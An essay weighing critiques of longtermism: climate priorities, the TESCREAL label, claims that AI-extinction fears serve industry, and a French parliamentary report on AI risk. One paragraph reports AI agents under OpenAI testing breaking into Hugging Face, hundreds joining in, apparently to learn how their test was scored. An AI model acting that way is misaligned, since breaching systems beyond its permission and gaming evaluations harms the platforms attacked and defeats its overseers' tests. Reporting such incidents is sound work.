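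The critics are right that strong longtermism treats extinction as far worse than a disaster that killed 99% of people. In the illustrative example, the disaster would cause about 7.9 billion deaths, while extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives. That makes extinction more than a hundred times worse on this view, assuming the survivors of the disaster recovered. But this ranking does not make the 99% disaster acceptable. If $1 million could lower the chance of that disaster by one in a million, it would save about 7,900 lives in expectation, far more than either of the original gifts. A strong longtermist would then have to fund climate work first. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, such as how likely a warming world is to collapse for good and how much an extra million dollars would help.

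Concern for the long term can also be a reason to do more about the climate. Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, observe that climate policy often covers only the next century. Most of the carbon dioxide emitted today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but 20–35% can stay for thousands of years longer. Emitting it is one of the clearest cases of a present action with predictable effects on the distant future, and the weaker view depends on such cases.

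### Long-term thinking without longtermism

Many of these critics want people to think further ahead. In Current Affairs, Torres warns readers not to confuse longtermism with "long-term thinking", and a former longtermist makes the same distinction in the New Statesman. The former longtermist writes that climate change will last about 10,000 years and harm 400 generations of 25 years each. The claim that these generations' suffering "counts just as much as ours" is consistent with MacAskill's view.

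The philosopher Rupert Read says in an essay for The Conversation that we should care more about the world in 1,000 years, when most of its ice will have melted, but that a narrower doctrine has "in effect" captured the word "long-termist". In another essay, *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, he asks us to plan for the seventh generation and even the 777th, which is more than 19,000 years away at 25 years per generation. So the two sides do not differ in how far ahead they look, and they seem to differ little on whether future people matter.

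In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Read and Torres accuse MacAskill of reducing people, animals and the climate to calculations about maximising value, with the aim of creating as many humans or "posthumans" as possible. They distinguish moderate from radical longtermism and think MacAskill sympathises with the radical kind. Their criticism is strong against a view that adds up lives without limit, but has much less force against the weaker view that the long-term future is one key priority among others. Read seems to hold that weaker view himself, though he would dislike being called a longtermist.

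Tabas also contrasts the neo-futurists with the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, whose 1979 book French readers know as *Le principe responsabilité*. Tabas calls Jonas's ethics of the future "clairement technophobe" (clearly hostile to technology) and the neo-futurists' ethics very favourable to it. Jonas argued that we must never gamble with humanity's existence and should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. A longtermist could agree with much of this. But for Jonas, the duty is to ensure that there are people living genuinely human lives. That duty does not grow with the number of people who might exist, so the promise of 10⁵⁸ descendants would not justify a dangerous technology.

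The critics' distinction is slightly harder to see in French, mainly because of the adjective. Read can use "long-termist", with a hyphen, for the attitude we need and "longtermism" for the doctrine. But a French translator who wrote that humanity must become *plus long-termiste* would be using the word that Garond's translation of Tabas uses for the doctrine's followers. A French environmentalist who accuses the government of *court-termisme* might also seem to be recommending *long-termisme*.

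The solution is to write *penser à long terme* (to think long-term), which nobody would take for the name of a philosophy. English speakers sometimes misunderstand "longtermist" too. In the New Statesman essay, the author begins by confessing to having been a longtermist and immediately adds: "That doesn't mean what you think it does".

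## Is long-termisme the ideology of Silicon Valley and the source of fears about AI?

French critics of Silicon Valley often treat three claims as one: that technology leaders believe in long-termisme, that it serves their interests, and that the fear of AI wiping out humanity depends on it. Any of these could be true without the others. An executive could repeat longtermist arguments out of self-interest without believing them, or believe them and lose money by acting on them.

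The claims also need different evidence. To show that leaders believe the doctrine, a critic needs statements from enough of them to represent the industry, preferably backed by decisions that required some sacrifice. To show that the doctrine serves them, the critic has to trace money or lenient laws to arguments about the far future in particular, because talk of very powerful machines might have the same effect. And if the fear of extinction depends on the doctrine, people who care only about those now alive should have no reason to share it.

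### What technology leaders believe

Critics who say that Silicon Valley has an ideology often call it TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and Gebru coined in 2023. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*, an article for a London student newspaper). According to Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, extropians want to settle space and create minds very unlike ours, and cosmism is nearly the same as extropianism. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.

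Brennan thinks the label does have a use, because an outsider who comes across the writing of Yudkowsky or the investor Marc Andreessen may need to have their shared assumptions pointed out. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of sick children. Yet both assume that AI is one of the most important technologies for the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about a great deal.

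Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. It is not unusual for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. This is a serious problem for anyone using the acronym as evidence of what executives believe. If it covers both people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up, we cannot infer from it whether any of them is a longtermist. Tabas's term "néo-futuristes" has the same problem.

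The French writers on *technofascisme* start from different ideas. When interviewers asked Hadjadji and Tesquet for the "archaeology" of the thinking around Trump, Hadjadji began with libertarianism, especially paleolibertarianism, an authoritarian branch that grew out of an alliance with the right of the Republican Party in the 1980s and 1990s. The clearest example was Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who argued for a return to a kind of monarchy and for physically excluding welfare recipients, environmentalists, communists and homosexuals from the community. This programme is about who may live where today and doesn't depend on any view about people in the distant future.

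One of the interviewers, Jean-Louis Missika, added that even Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel were in a minority in Silicon Valley. He said the other bosses had come to support Trump for practical reasons and would adapt if the Democrats won. Tesquet replied that this was why some American nationalists distrusted the technology elite, though they saw Thiel as a true ideologue. If Missika is right, attributing a single ideology to the industry is risky.

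The American government has become openly hostile to effective altruism. Mathur reports that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". A year earlier, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp had written in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that longtermism and effective altruism aligned well with Silicon Valley's political allies, "especially from the current US administration". That claim now looks wrong, at least for effective altruism.

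The evidence is better for particular people. Musk endorsed MacAskill's book and helped to pay for Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Anthropic has close ties to effective altruists. But Regnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, warns that concentrating on Trump, Musk and Thiel makes the problem seem to come from elsewhere, when the same "tentation technoréactionnaire" is taking root in France. Blaming a doctrine from Oxford could also make the problem seem foreign.

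### Who profits from the end of the world?

Prévost argues that warnings about AI serve the interests of the people who profit from it. According to the publisher's summary of *Les prophètes de l'IA*, something odd happened in 2023, when the people getting rich from generative AI announced that it could wipe us all out and called for a moratorium on research. The summary describes them as child kings playing messiah, who use shock and awe to keep control of their tool. In this account, AI cannot end the world, but it does threaten civil society and our freedoms. The French description of the book says that AI start-ups now sell investors "l'imminence de la fin des temps" (the imminent end of times), with a machine so intelligent that it could save or annihilate us.

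The argument returned to the French press in 2026. Benoit (2026) wrote in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* that the deliberately vague notion of "risque existentiel" attracts investors, lets the AI giants write the rules, and makes people forget the energy AI uses and the jobs it threatens. *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), in the trade-union magazine NVO, likewise argued that the belief lets technology companies steer democratic debate and influence regulation.

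Companies do promote superintelligence. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, points to SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 and was still worth more than $2 trillion that September. A major part of its pitch to investors was that the industry was close to building a machine that would surpass human intellect. But the attraction is the promise that such a machine would solve humanity's problems, and a warning that it might kill the shareholders may put people off.

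France shows some sign of this. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports an OpinionWay survey in which 42% of respondents wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it for a time, and only 8% wanted to speed it up. CeSIA, a French AI-safety organisation, commissioned the poll, and the respondents may have been thinking of their jobs more than of extinction. Still, if the industry has been using fear to win over the French public, it has not worked.

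AlgorithmWatch explains the motive more precisely. A company can worry about superintelligence in public at no financial cost, because its profits are safe if the technology stays under control and won't matter if it escapes and kills everyone. Worrying also lets the company look responsible while avoiding blame for the harm it does now. This explains well why a company might pay for research on controlling future machines, but not why anyone in the industry would ask for a pause, which would cost money immediately. Some critics reply that Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause so that his AI company could catch up. That may be true of Musk, but over 33,000 people signed, and most of them had no AI company.

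Prévost's word "sell" also suggests something different from the language of belief. In the interview on *technofascisme*, Hadjadji offered a "more Marxist" reading, in which ideology is a veil and Thiel's biblical talk distracts from his aim of advancing companies he has invested in, above all the surveillance firm Palantir. Tesquet heard real anxiety, and thought that these men often mix up the end of the world they announce with the prospect of their own end. If the talk is only a veil, it is weak evidence of what they believe. A critic can hold that some leaders are sincere and others are not, but should then say which.

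Knowing who profits from a warning doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Makers of smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but that isn't evidence of how often houses burn. NVO also claims that research has tirelessly refuted the danger itself, which is too strong. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited AI researcher, takes the danger seriously, and so do other specialists.

The sales argument also works without long-termisme. The promise of a godlike machine can impress an investor who cares only about the next ten years, and a minister who gives no thought to the distant future can still let AI companies draft the law. Prévost, Benoit and NVO may be right that fear of AI is good for business, but this would not show that long-termisme makes it profitable.

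### Parliament's three camps

French legislators had examined the same fears in 2024. The deputy Sabatou and the senators Chaize and Narassiguin wrote a report on AI for OPECST, the joint office that advises both houses of parliament on science and technology. The report, which the Sénat published that November, has twelve pages on existential risk and the "singularity", the point at which machines would surpass humans in everything.

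The rapporteurs consider artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any human cognitive task, possible but far from certain. They consider the singularity less likely, and an existential risk arising from it less likely still. This order is right if each step requires the one before, but we can't infer from it how small the final risk is. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the risk would be one in eight. The rapporteurs give no figures, though they do write that general intelligence would be "assez probable" (fairly likely) if AI keeps improving as developers add computing power and data.

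The rapporteurs then sort the experts into three camps. The *techno-pessimistes*, such as Bostrom and Musk, see AI as an existential risk and propose either a moratorium or transhumanism, so that humans can keep up. The *pessimistes modérés* (moderate pessimists) don't know whether general intelligence will arrive, but think the consequences would be so large that we should prepare. Bengio, the main example, told them his position was "agnostique". The *techno-optimistes*, such as Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, think strong AI is out of reach for now and would rather deal with tangible problems. The rapporteurs clearly prefer this last approach, which they say lends itself better to pragmatic regulation.

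The rapporteurs blame the fear mainly on transhumanism. The word *long-termisme* does not appear in these twelve pages, although one of their witnesses was Ganascia, who lectured on *longtermisme* that same year. Ganascia accused the technology giants of "double discours" (double talk) because they warn about AI and then sell something to protect us from it, such as the brain implants of Musk's company Neuralink. Another witness, the entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre, thought humanity would most likely end up accepting technological enhancement of the brain. The rapporteurs concluded that techno-pessimism is sometimes a "faux nez" (false nose, or disguise) for transhumanism.

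American critics use the same image. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern for AI safety. Its better argument is Yudkowsky's forecasting record. In 1996 he announced that the singularity would come in 2021, and he also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. This record is a reason to doubt his latest forecast, whatever he thinks of transhumanism, but it is no reason to doubt Bengio's.

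Parts of the report are out of date. The rapporteurs cited claims from 2024 that progress in AI models was stalling, but the models have improved rapidly since. LeCun had told them that AI was still very far from mastering complex planning or acting autonomously. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The break-in shows that agents can work together to do harm that nobody asked for, but not that they could kill everyone or would want to. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

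French AI-safety groups were more worried than the rapporteurs. A government commission titled its 2024 report *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("our ambition for France"), and the groups responded with a counter-report titled *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("our fears for France").

### Fear without the far future

Siméon Campos, of the organisation SaferAI, told the rapporteurs that AI would probably cause his own death. They counted him among the techno-pessimists, though he was optimistic about AI's short-term benefits. Someone who expects AI to kill him has a reason to object to it that doesn't depend on longtermism's concern for the distant future.

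The same holds for everyone else alive. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on making AI safer. At the $5,000 per life used earlier, that money would save 2 million people through health charities. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation and without counting future generations, the safety spending would have to lower the risk of extinction in their lifetimes by one in 4,000. Someone who puts that risk at 5% only has to believe that the money would remove a two-hundredth of it.

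Fear of AI can depend on long-termisme, but only in people who think extinction is very unlikely. If the risk is one in 100,000, removing it would save an expected 80,000 people alive today, far fewer than the charities would save. Someone who still preferred to spend the $10 billion on AI safety would need another reason, such as the trillions of future lives that extinction would prevent.

Most people who worry about AI do not do so because of longtermism. According to Brennan, they generally expect advanced AI long before 2100, and hardly anyone reshapes their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that philosophy has little to do with it. On this view, people who think AI might kill us within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry about the climate.

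Brennan's own example suggests that this is slightly too strong. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that someone who is not a longtermist should perhaps give climate change a bit more priority in response, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. They agree on the probability but reach very different policies, so the philosophy does matter for how much we should give up to avoid a small risk.

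The critics are partly right about the history. People who cared about humanity's long-term prospects built many of the institutions that study AI risk. AlgorithmWatch notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy, which grew out of effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. But the fear is much older. The parliamentary report quotes the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

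### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Even people who fear AI for their own sake could be drawing attention away from the damage it already does. AlgorithmWatch argues that longtermists' expected-value calculations make this distraction unavoidable, because endless future generations will always outweigh human rights and working conditions. The group says work on present harms and work on future risks could in theory inform each other, but one framework "is designed to override the other".

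This is a fair criticism of strong longtermism when it relies on very large numbers, and AlgorithmWatch defines longtermism as the view that far-future effects should "dominate" decisions. AlgorithmWatch also accepts that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, which is most of the weaker form of longtermism. Someone who fears for the 8 billion people alive now can't multiply the risk by an infinite number of future people, and so has to weigh a possible disaster against discrimination or pollution today, as governments do when they plan for earthquakes.

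Besides the $336 million, AlgorithmWatch points to a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This is good evidence of influence. To show that distraction is happening in practice, one would also need to know what the senators would otherwise have done, or whether the money would have gone to work on biased algorithms rather than, for example, malaria nets.

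The French parliamentary report is a small piece of evidence against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's other harms. It covers disinformation, faked videos and cyberattacks just before the pages on existential risk, and AI's effects on attention soon afterwards. But it was written by sceptics, who may have been harder to distract than most.

The charge is strongest when lawmakers must choose which AI systems to regulate. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would do nothing for a family that loses its benefits because a simple program wrongly flagged it for fraud. A legislature that passed such rules and stopped there would have neglected a present harm. Other measures, such as independent audits, could help with both present harms and the risks from powerful models. In the OpinionWay poll, 62% of respondents wanted AI to put "la sécurité, les droits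 et l'éthique" (safety, rights and ethics) first, against 21% for performance and innovation. The question combined safety and rights in one option, so we can't tell which people would rank higher.

French critics also disagree about which problems talk of extinction hides. Benoit points to energy and jobs. Fourquet and Cattan (2026), in *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, think the real danger is to democracy. La Vie des idées (2025) asks readers to give up the ideologies of AI and the singularity, which project us into a "futur fantasmatique" (fantasy future), and to ask how these industries will change our minds and our collective life. It would place AI within the long history of writing systems, so it is hardly objecting to taking a long view.

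AlgorithmWatch even makes an argument that would give a longtermist who accepted it good reason to donate to the group. Human rights violations may erode democracy, a weakened democracy may fail to cooperate with others, and the world may then be unable to deal with a threat to its existence. The group thinks this path to collapse is about as plausible as an AI escaping control, and complains that longtermists give it far less attention.
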